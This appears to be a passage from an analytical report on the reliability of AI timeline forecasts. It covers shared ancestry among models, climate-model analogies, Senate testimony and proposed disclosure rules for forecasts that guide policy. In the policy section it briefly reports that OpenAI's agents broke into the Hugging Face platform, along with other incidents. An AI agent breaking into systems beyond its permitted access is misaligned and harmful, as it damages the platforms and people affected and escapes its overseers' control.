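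The pattern also depends on what people were forecasting. *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress overall than has occurred, but its revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### Why agreement can mislead

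In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts from expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved to earlier dates. They treat these methods as independent and say that the consistent shift strengthens the signal, but warn that all of them have significant limitations. The median date in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. On the forecasting site Metaculus, it moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

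But the RAND report also describes Cotra's and Davidson's models as shaping expectations across research, industry and government. Survey respondents and Metaculus forecasters are part of that audience, so their agreement with the models is not fully independent. They have also all watched the same AI systems improve, which is a good reason to change their minds but is still one piece of evidence, however many people respond to it.

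The five forecasts in the table are even more closely related. Roodman, Cotra and Davidson did their work for Open Philanthropy. Roodman reviewed a draft of Cotra's report, and Davidson built his model on the report. Cotra now works at METR, where Jurkovic was an intern when he helped write the *AI 2027* forecast. Both of the AI Futures Project's models used METR's trend, and Kokotajlo says working with Cotra's spreadsheet changed his intuitions.

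Forecasters also borrow individual numbers from one another. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time for coding uplift partly out of deference to Lifland, who made his own forecast in the same post. The November update by Lifland and colleagues lists six approaches, most of which rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures. One is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, whose plausible settings were partly determined using the full model, and another is a small model by Davidson.

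### How shared ancestry reduces the number of forecasts

Climate modelling groups share literature, formulas, test data and even sections of code, as Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*. Institutions with enough money and interest submit models to the major comparisons, and nobody designs the resulting collection. Agreement among these models may not mean that a result is robust, and the spread of their results may be a poor guide to the probability of each outcome.

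One way to detect dependence between climate models is to trace which parts they share. Abramowitz and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Boé counted the major components, such as the atmosphere or sea ice, that each pair of models shared. Sharing even one component made a pair's results measurably closer. Other researchers grouped models by their simulated temperature and rainfall alone, and the resulting family tree closely matched the models' shared components.

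If the errors of n models are independent and equally large, the variance of their average error is 1/n of a single model's. Correlated errors do not cancel as well. If every pair of models has the same error correlation, r, the standard formula for the variance of an average gives

effective number of models = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Number of models | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
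| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.5 between models, the effective number of independent models stays below 2, however many are added. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts, and doing so would be hard because so few of them have resolved. But Kokotajlo's three methods for dating the Automated Coder shared so much that their agreement probably provides little more evidence than one forecast would.

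As a general rule, Abramowitz and colleagues recommend counting one model per institution, but also removing near-copies from different institutions and keeping models from the same institution that differ significantly. Applied to AI, this rule would keep Roodman's model, because its data and equation have little to do with Cotra's. It would count Davidson's model and Cotra's biological anchors report as one model, and the first *AI 2027* method and METR's trend as another. The AI Futures Model is harder to place, since it started from METR's trend but now has other inputs. That leaves three or four forecasts, and AI does not appear in Roodman's.

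Climate models should agree wherever observations have settled the physics, so it is not a weakness that they share the same equations of fluid motion. Independence matters for the processes that observations do not settle. Likewise, two AI forecasts can use the same well-measured figure for chip sales with little harm, but it matters much more if they share a guess about how quickly AI will automate research.

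Choosing models by how well they fit the past does not solve the problem. A 2018 study by Herger and others found that choosing climate models for performance alone could produce a worse average than choosing them at random, because the best performers may share the same errors. The researchers also treated one model's simulation as the real world, chose the other models that best matched its past, and checked them against its future. Models that matched the past average temperature continued to do well, but those that matched the past warming trend did not. AI forecasters mostly choose models that match a trend, though the climate result may not apply to AI.

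Selecting for a single quantity can also create false confidence. An Australian study, summarised in the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes' *How climate projections change with different model subsets*, found that doing so worsened estimates of other quantities and made uncertainty ranges too narrow. The AI Futures Project took a similar risk in November when it kept only the simulations that matched one estimate of how much AI was speeding up research.

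### What climate models have that AI forecasts lack

Climate modellers work within much tighter limits than AI forecasters do, and this is a bigger difference than the number of free parameters. In one recent retuning of a climate model, modellers adjusted 13 parameters.

Some of those limits come from physics. Energy is conserved, so if a modeller makes the clouds reflect less sunlight, the extra heat has to go somewhere, and observations of the ocean, ice and air can show whether the result is plausible. No comparable law determines how much research the next improvement in algorithms will take. The rate at which a warming planet loses extra heat differs about threefold between climate models, while Epoch AI's 80% range for annual gains in algorithmic efficiency is twofold to fiftyfold. Over five years, those gains would compound to 32-fold at the low end and more than 300 million-fold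 at the high end.

Climate scientists also have more data, though the difference is smaller than one might expect. Abramowitz and colleagues note that most tests can use only 60 years or less of high-quality observations. They also give a rough rule of about ten data points per predictor for simple regressions. Roodman's 36 observations for four parameters come close to that. METR's trend had 11 points when the *AI 2027* forecasters used it, barely enough for one parameter by this rule. The forecasters took many of their inputs from elsewhere, so the small number of points does not invalidate their model, but it does limit what they could infer from the trend alone.

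The most important difference is how long the main mechanism has been operating. Greenhouse gases affected the climate throughout the period that modellers use for testing, and the ice ages provide evidence from very different conditions. But AI had hardly begun to speed up AI research before 2025, so a model can match every earlier observation and still be badly wrong about this feedback, which determines the date it forecasts.

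This also makes failures harder to diagnose. Hausfather and colleagues had independent estimates of forcing, so they could tell model errors from input errors. If an AI forecaster tried to do the same by dividing gains in capability by growth in effective compute, the calculation would be partly circular, because researchers estimate the algorithmic part of effective compute from gains in capability. They can measure only the physical part independently.

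AI forecasting also has fewer independent teams than climate modelling. Twenty-three climate modelling centres answered the 2014 survey on tuning, and although they share code, several have built large parts of their models themselves. Sarma and colleagues report that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested Cotra's or Davidson's model.

AI forecasters can learn from their mistakes faster than climate modelers can. Some climate projections from the 1970s took decades to test, whereas results from new AI models showed within eight months that METR's seven-month doubling time was probably too long. But these tests cover intermediate measures such as time horizons, and nobody can yet test how well those measures predict the automation of research.

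### "What we think might be happening in Jupiter"

The critic who accused the *AI 2027* forecasters of double counting also asked Lifland to imagine climate researchers publishing a model in which carbon's effect on the environment became anywhere from twice to infinitely larger in 2028, because "that's what we think might be happening in Jupiter". Lifland did not understand the analogy, since his model was about events on Earth. The critic explained that Jupiter stood for human beings, because part of the case for accelerating progress rested on how people cope with longer tasks, and language models are not people.

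Lifland answered that climate is fundamentally easier to model quantitatively than the arrival of human-level AI. He believed climate researchers also disagreed about parameters on qualitative grounds, though he said he was far from an expert. He thought that forecasting AI is important and requires estimating several important parameters by intuition, and that publishing those estimates in a model is better than giving a date with a vague justification. He also pointed out that intelligence analysts and superforecasters often make useful forecasts from intuitive estimates.

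The analogy is somewhat unfair. The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, so it is natural to compare AI with people, and the forecasters also had METR's data. But the critic was right that neither the comparison nor the data justified shortening each doubling by exactly 10%. Lifland was also right about climate science, as the tuning of cloud parameters shows. His answer is a reason to publish a model built on guesses, but also a reason to trust its dates less than a climate projection.

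### Stricter disclosure or structured opinion

AI forecasters should therefore disclose more than climate modellers do. Physics and long records can expose a bad choice in a climate model even if its builders never mention it, whereas readers of an AI forecast depend much more on the forecaster's own account. The critic did not object to publishing such models, but wanted the most restrictive assumptions stated at the front instead of in appendices, and public tests of how changing them affects the results. Lifland agreed that more of these tests would be better in an ideal world, but said they would have taken much longer and guessed that they would have led to similar conclusions about 2027. Since later corrections moved the model's median by more than two years, the tests would probably have been worth the time.

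The other conclusion is that people should judge these forecasts as structured opinion, personal judgements that a model makes consistent and easy to inspect. Another participant in the online debate argued that forecasters who pick both the curve and the sensitive parameters by intuition might as well draw the graph by hand. A defender of *AI 2027* replied that the forecasters had never derived their worldview from the model and used it only to check that their worldview did not contradict existing trends. The objection is that almost any worldview would pass this check if forecasters had enough freedom to choose curves and parameters.

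Lifland accepted part of this criticism. He said he had tried not to tune the parameters to his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent, and that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. But he also said that the modelling had changed his mind and was a significant reason Kokotajlo moved his forecast to 2028. If so, the model did more than illustrate opinions they already held.

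If the forecasts are opinions, their precision is also questionable. One commenter argued that intuition is only as reliable as the feedback that trained it, and nobody has had feedback on the arrival of human-level AI. A forecaster who cannot say why a median should be 40 instead of 50 should therefore report the range from 40 to 50. Someone else objected that this means refusing to give a median. But the range would show readers how firmly the forecaster holds the number, which even a wide probability distribution does not show if its centre was chosen arbitrarily.

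The two conclusions suit different forecasts. Roodman's model and METR's trend make statistical claims that anyone with the data can check. The *AI 2027* timelines model and the AI Futures Model are closer to structured opinion, so the forecasters' record matters more. A good record in other fields may not be enough, since superforecasters were among the least accurate groups in Todd's comparison. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts so far, but its record covers less than two years, and the most important events it predicts are still in the future.

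## What a forecast meant to guide policy should disclose

On 30 September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that AI companies might automate their whole research process "any year now". He gave this about a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2028. Six weeks later, he and the other forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought it would probably happen in 2027.

It was reasonable to change the forecast date in response to new evidence, but anyone planning around the first date needed to know what it depended on and how easily it could change. AI developers that sign the European Union's code of practice already promise to disclose some of this about their own forecasts, and medicine has detailed rules for reporting prediction models, but no such rules cover the independent forecasts that legislators hear.

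### How the forecasts reach governments

*Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives the text of Kokotajlo's five-minute talk. In it, he called the 50% a personal guess and mentioned no range, model or assumptions, though he also submitted longer written testimony. The figure agrees with his August forecast, which gave even odds that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. He did not mention in the talk that this forecast assumed nobody would deliberately slow AI development, or that his colleagues' dates were later than his.

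The assumption mattered because the senators were discussing whether to slow AI down. The hearing came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the senators disagreed about whether a slowdown would give China the lead.

Kokotajlo recommended moving computing power away from AI research. He said OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about half of their computing power on this research, and gave 10% as an example of a lower share. The effect of such a cut depends on a parameter nobody has measured well. In Redwood Research's formula, algorithmic progress depends on research labour to the power of 0.55 and experiment compute to the power of 0.45. The table shows what happens if experiment compute falls to a fifth and labour stays the same.

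| Exponent on labour | Exponent on compute | Pace of algorithmic progress after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 62% of the old pace |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 48% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 32% |

Redwood Research considers all three exponents on labour at least somewhat plausible. A guess about this parameter therefore affects the policy advice as well as the date.

Forecasters also meet legislators in private. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Ajeya Cotra would speak at a bipartisan briefing on 16 September, alongside the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark. The article introduced her as an investigator of the Hugging Face incident, not as a forecaster. Cotra and Kokotajlo also gave feedback on the RAND report on AI forecasting by Sarma and colleagues, whose advice is mainly for the US government.

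Some forecasters also propose policies. The AI Futures Project published suggestions for American AI regulation on 5 August 2026, eleven days before its August forecast. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for a pause or a substantial slowdown in the same post that moved their dates to 2027. This overlap is a reason to make the forecast easy to check separately from the recommendation. It is not evidence of bias, because people who expect a danger soon will naturally want to prevent it.

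Qualifications tend to get lost as a forecast spreads. More than seven months after publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The RAND report, published after that note, still says Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. That may compare a most likely year with a median, which would make the revision look larger than it was.

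### What the EU code asks of developers

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks developers to forecast their own progress. Independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, chaired the groups that wrote its safety and security chapter. Companies that sign the chapter define tiers of risk for their models and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

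Companies may give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts they produce together. They must justify the estimate, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties". They review the whole framework at least once a year, and every update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. The EU's AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days.

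METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sketches such a tier for AI research. The tier begins when a model can complete, with 50% reliability, realistic machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or when it makes researchers more than twice as fast. The AI Futures Project extrapolates nearly the same quantities, and the same measurement problems apply. In METR's tests, leading models can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, but those tasks are tidier than most real projects. METR's study of programmers found a speedup of at most 1.2x, while Anthropic's staff reported 4x. A company has to choose a measurement before it can forecast when it will reach this tier, and by some measurements it would already have reached it.

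The code doesn't address several problems with the forecasts by Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project. It doesn't require companies to say whether they saw the resulting date before settling on their assumptions, run a hindcast, make short-term predictions, or separate a model's output from a manager's opinion of it. A company could comply by writing a paragraph of plausible reasoning that nobody can test for years.

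There is also some doubt about how carefully companies will follow the code. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' safety frameworks against criteria from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18%. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could have improved substantially by adopting each other's practices. The scores cover risk management as a whole, not timeline estimates. Companies and the AI Office met in July 2026 to discuss putting the code into practice. CADE's summary, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, lists monitoring, competitors' unsafe systems and copyright as the topics and does not mention timelines.

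### Reporting rules in other fields

Doctors use prediction models to estimate things like a patient's risk of heart disease over the next ten years. Many papers on these models used to leave out information that readers needed in order to use or check them. In 2015, Gary Collins and colleagues published TRIPOD, a checklist of 22 items that such a paper should report. A 2024 version, which also covers machine learning, has 27 items.

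Under TRIPOD, researchers should report where their data came from, how they handled missing values and how they chose the variables. They should publish the whole equation, with every coefficient, so that someone else can calculate a patient's risk. They should also state whether they tested the model on the patients they used to build it, on patients they held back, or on patients from another time or place.

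These items suit AI forecasts well, but TRIPOD was designed for events that happen often. Researchers can check a heart disease model against the outcomes of thousands of patients. The automation of AI research will happen at most once, so forecasters have to test intermediate predictions instead.

Preregistration is meant to keep researchers from choosing their methods after seeing their results. Before collecting or analysing data, they file a time-stamped plan stating what they will measure and how. Leading medical journals have required this for clinical trials since 2005. An AI forecaster can easily run a model, dislike the date it gives and change a parameter. The equivalent of preregistration would be to file the parameter values, with reasons, before first running the model.

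Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing in 2013 for models that influence policy. An ordinary sensitivity analysis takes the model as given and varies its inputs. An auditor also asks who built the model and why, looks for unstated assumptions, and checks whether the model answers the right question. Another check is whether someone has exaggerated or understated the uncertainty to suit a purpose. A company facing regulation might benefit from more apparent uncertainty, and a campaigner from less. The European Commission's guidance on assessing policies recommends the method when the people affected disagree about the nature of the problem.

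In 2020, Saltelli and 21 colleagues published a manifesto in *Nature*, *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*. It urges modellers to consider their assumptions, the temptation to overcomplicate models, how they frame a question, the consequences of publishing a number, and what nobody knows. One of its examples is the American government's safety model for a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain. The model combined 286 smaller models with thousands of parameters. But the time water would take to seep down to the waste, an important quantity, was uncertain by a factor of about a thousand, so the rest of the detail added little. The AI Futures Model has a milder version of this problem, since one of its 33 parameters could move a forecast date by 21 years.

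### Whether such rules change practice

Publishing a checklist seems to achieve little by itself. Amir Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues compared papers on prediction models in seven leading medical journals before and after the TRIPOD checklist was published. The papers reported 74% of the items before and 76% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues examined 152 papers from 2018 and 2019 on machine learning models, several years after TRIPOD appeared, and found that the median paper reported only 39% of the items.

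Good advice has not made sensitivity analysis reliable either. In 2019, Saltelli and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers that included a sensitivity analysis and found that 42% did not properly explore the possible combinations of inputs.

The evidence for preregistration is more encouraging. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied 55 large trials, funded by a US government institute, of ways to treat or prevent heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when registration had become normal. Other aspects of the trials also changed, so registration may not explain the whole difference, but it made it harder to present a failed trial as a success.

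Psychology has a stricter arrangement called a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the results whatever they are. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44% of registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Some of that gap may exist because researchers choose this format for riskier ideas.

Registration works less well when nobody compares the plan with the paper. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals. In 58 of the trials, they found unexplained differences serious enough to write to the journal about. The journals published 23 of the letters.

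Rules therefore seem to work best when someone requires the information before results are known and someone else checks it later. Nobody does either for independent AI forecasts, most of which appear on the forecasters' own websites. A Senate committee could ask witnesses to attach a completed disclosure sheet to their written testimony. The AI Office could ask the same of companies that sign the code, and organisations that fund forecasting could make the sheet a condition of a grant.

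### Eight disclosures

The following list is this reference's proposal, not an existing standard. Each item would have exposed or prevented a problem in one of the forecasts.

| | What to disclose | The problem behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every parameter, with its source and whether the forecaster measured, fitted or judged it | The *AI 2027* write-up described a fitted curve, but the code used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves |
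| 2 | Which outputs the forecaster saw before fixing the parameters | Cotra left her evolution anchor high partly because a lower value would have looked strange beside another anchor |
| 3 | Which data tuned the model and which tested it | Two *AI 2027* authors treated new results as support for a curve that the team had drawn to fit the story |
| 4 | A hindcast, or the reason there is none | Nobody ran one for *AI 2027* before publication, so a bug worth nine months went unnoticed |
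| 5 | How far the headline date moves under other parameters and structures | Cotra gave no range for algorithmic progress, which caused most of her error |
| 6 | Dated predictions for the near future | The AI Futures Project reported only in November that its August model had given the speed-up seen by then less than a 4% chance |
| 7 | Each revision, divided into new data, changed parameters and changed structure | The estimated pace of events relative to *AI 2027* rose partly because the forecasters changed how they graded it |
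| 8 | Personal adjustments, kept apart from the model's output | The 2030 date that Alexander credited to Davidson's model depended on scenarios that Crox had written outside it |

The first two items take little work if the forecaster starts early. Before the first run, the forecaster records the parameter values and the reasons for them in a dated public file. The forecaster adds any later changes to the same file, noting any results seen in between. The forecaster could still adjust a parameter after seeing an unwelcome forecast date, but readers would know about it. Such an adjustment is sometimes right, because an absurd result can reveal a mistake.

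A range under other assumptions is harder to produce. The usual method is to change one parameter at a time while holding the others at their central values. Saltelli and Paola Annoni showed in 2010 how little this covers. With three parameters, the possible combinations form a cube, and every combination tested this way lies inside the largest ball that fits in it. That ball fills 52% of the cube, but with ten parameters the equivalent ball fills only 0.25% of the space. The untested corners are the cases in which several inputs are wrong at once. In Kokotajlo's simplified model of the Automated Coder, changing one input at a time gave waits of 13 to 44 months, but changing both today's uplift and its growth rate to values from Anthropic's surveys gave a wait of five months.

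Forecasters should randomly sample many parameters together, as the AI Futures Project's simulations do, and repeat this with at least one other plausible model structure. They should also show the results for a few named combinations of assumptions, because a single wide distribution doesn't show which assumptions produce the early dates.

Dividing a revision among its causes can also mislead readers. When the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April 2026, Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time of the time horizon and lowered the threshold for the Automated Coder. In a simple exponential model, the two changes together move the forecast 25 months earlier, but the share due to each depends on which is applied first.

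| Order of the changes | Due to the doubling time | Due to the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time first | 19 months | 6 months |
| Threshold first | 16 months | 9 months |
| Average of the two | 17.5 months | 7.5 months |

The average is a fair summary when there are only two or three changes. With more, forecasters can at least state the order they used. The distinction between data and judgement is still approximate here, because METR's measurements influenced both changes.

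### The sheet filled in for one forecast

The table applies the eight items to Kokotajlo's forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* of August 2026, which gave November 2027 as the median date for the Automated Coder. It is a good example because it was the latest forecast before his testimony and disclosed more than most.

| | Entry | Disclosed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uplift today: 2x, judged from a METR study, a staff survey and one private estimate. Doubling time: 5 months, judged from surveys and colleagues' opinions. Threshold: 20x, judged from the full model's 32x. The full model has many more parameters, and the forecaster also chose how much weight each of its three methods received. | Mostly |
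| 2 | The forecasters did their best not to look at results. Lifland had seen those of the simplified uplift model. | Yes |
| 3 | Tuned to staff surveys, company revenue, METR's time horizons and a capability index. The projections of compute and staff dated from December 2025. No data held back for testing. | Partly |
| 4 | No hindcast, and no reason given. | No |
| 5 | 80% range of January 2027 to April 2030. Medians from the other two forecasters: January 2029 and January 2030. Readers can change parameters on a website. | Partly |
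| 6 | No list of near-term predictions. The simplified model implies an uplift of 3x in mid-January 2027 and 5x in mid-June. | No |
| 7 | Median moved about seven months earlier since April. The update describes the changes but not how much each one contributed. | Partly |
| 8 | The model's median was about a month later. Kokotajlo moved it earlier because of how *AI 2027* had fared, and narrowed the range slightly because his three methods agreed. | Yes |

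The update does best on the items that depend on candour. Brendan Halstead, for example, disclosed a much larger adjustment than Kokotajlo's. His version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

The gap in item 7 matters more than a seven-month shift suggests, because some of the changes behind the shift pushed in opposite directions. The old code assumed that AI was not yet speeding up its own development. As AI's help grew, that assumption would have made the forecast dates too early, so correcting it moved them later. The forecasters also changed the question to ignore any deliberate slowdown, which would tend to make the dates earlier. A reader who sees only the total shift can't tell how much of it came from news about AI.

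Near-term predictions would have been the most useful addition for the senators. The implied uplift of 5x by mid-June 2027 is a good test because a doubling time of 3.5 months would give 8.2x by then, and one of 10 months only 3x. The forecaster also has to say in advance which measurement will count. Otherwise, if METR's next study found 1.5x and Anthropic's staff reported 10x, people on both sides could claim to have been right.

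The sheet would not have warned anyone that METR was about to publish surprising evidence from Anthropic. But if item 6 had included the model's prediction of how much AI would be speeding up overall progress by November, the senators could have compared it with METR's estimate. Seeing that the estimate was far higher, they would have known that the date they had heard in September was outdated, without waiting for the forecasters to tell them.

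A witness with five minutes can't read out a table but can cover the most important points in a few sentences. Kokotajlo could have said that his 50% estimate was conditional on no deliberate slowdown, that colleagues using the same model expected a later date, that the main inputs were judgements, and that he had moved his forecast to an earlier date twice that year.

### Cost, confidentiality and gaming

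Most of the sheet only records decisions that a forecaster has already made, which should limit the extra work for small groups that need to publish quickly. Lifland and colleagues, for example, rushed to publish their November forecast because they considered it urgent, and warned that it might contain errors. A hindcast and a proper range take longer, but they take the least time for small models. Thomas Kwa spent about 15 hours on his whole eight-parameter model.

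How much a forecast should disclose also depends on how people will use it. The EU code similarly calls for more detailed documentation from companies where the risk is greater. A blog post could include only the first two items and the last, while a forecast offered as evidence to a legislature should include all eight. In an emergency, a forecaster could publish the predicted date first, mark the unfinished items, and complete the sheet within a few weeks.

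Confidential evidence is harder to disclose. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative about the pace of its research, and Kokotajlo's August forecast used a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt. A forecaster can still name the confidential source, say who has examined it and publish the forecast both with and without it. In this case the difference is large. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave only a 50% chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Afterwards, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

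Under the EU code, the AI Office receives a company's timeline estimates unredacted, including details the public can't see, so its staff could check the evidence and publish a short opinion on whether it supports the date. American legislators have no equivalent access. In his testimony, Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on site.

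Forecasters could also game the sheet by running the model privately before filing their parameters, or by choosing near-term predictions that are almost certain to come true. Nobody can rule out private runs, but critics or a committee's staff could limit easy predictions by choosing some of the questions. Useful questions are those on which rival forecasts disagree. If two forecasts give an event probabilities of 4% and 20%, its occurrence favours the second by five to one, whereas if they give it 95% and 94%, its occurrence hardly favours either. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project invited the public to predict benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion for the year, and the responses could supply rival forecasts on the same questions.

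### Whether disclosure could do harm

A completed sheet might make a weak forecast look scientific. In medicine, a paper can report every TRIPOD item and still describe a bad model, so researchers use a separate tool, PROBAST, to judge whether a model is likely to be biased. Likewise, nobody should turn the eight disclosures into a score or a certificate. A forecast with six items complete is not necessarily better than one with four, and the most important entry may be an admission that no hindcast was done.

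Some people would go further and keep very uncertain numbers out of policy debates, and they have a reasonable case. A date is easier to remember than its qualifications, as the misunderstandings about *AI 2027* show. Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip companies adopted it as a target and planned their investment around it. A forecast of imminent AI could likewise attract money that speeds AI up, or prompt regulation that slows it down.

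Officials can't avoid assumptions about timing. A government that makes no preparations is acting as if advanced AI is many years away, and without a published forecast nobody can examine that assumption. Saltelli and colleagues, who are among the strongest critics of careless modelling, call in their manifesto for full disclosure, not for an end to the use of numbers in policy.

Sarma and colleagues suggest making forecasts conditional, so that officials can see how a decision would change the outcome. They also suggest tying plans to observable events as well as dates. For example, they say governments should reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. Leading models can already finish tasks of about one working week half the time. If that length keeps doubling every 3.6 to 4.3 months, it will reach two weeks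 in March 2027. A government that had adopted this trigger would need to decide soon which tests count and what success rate to require, but not whether full automation is coming in 2027 or 2035.
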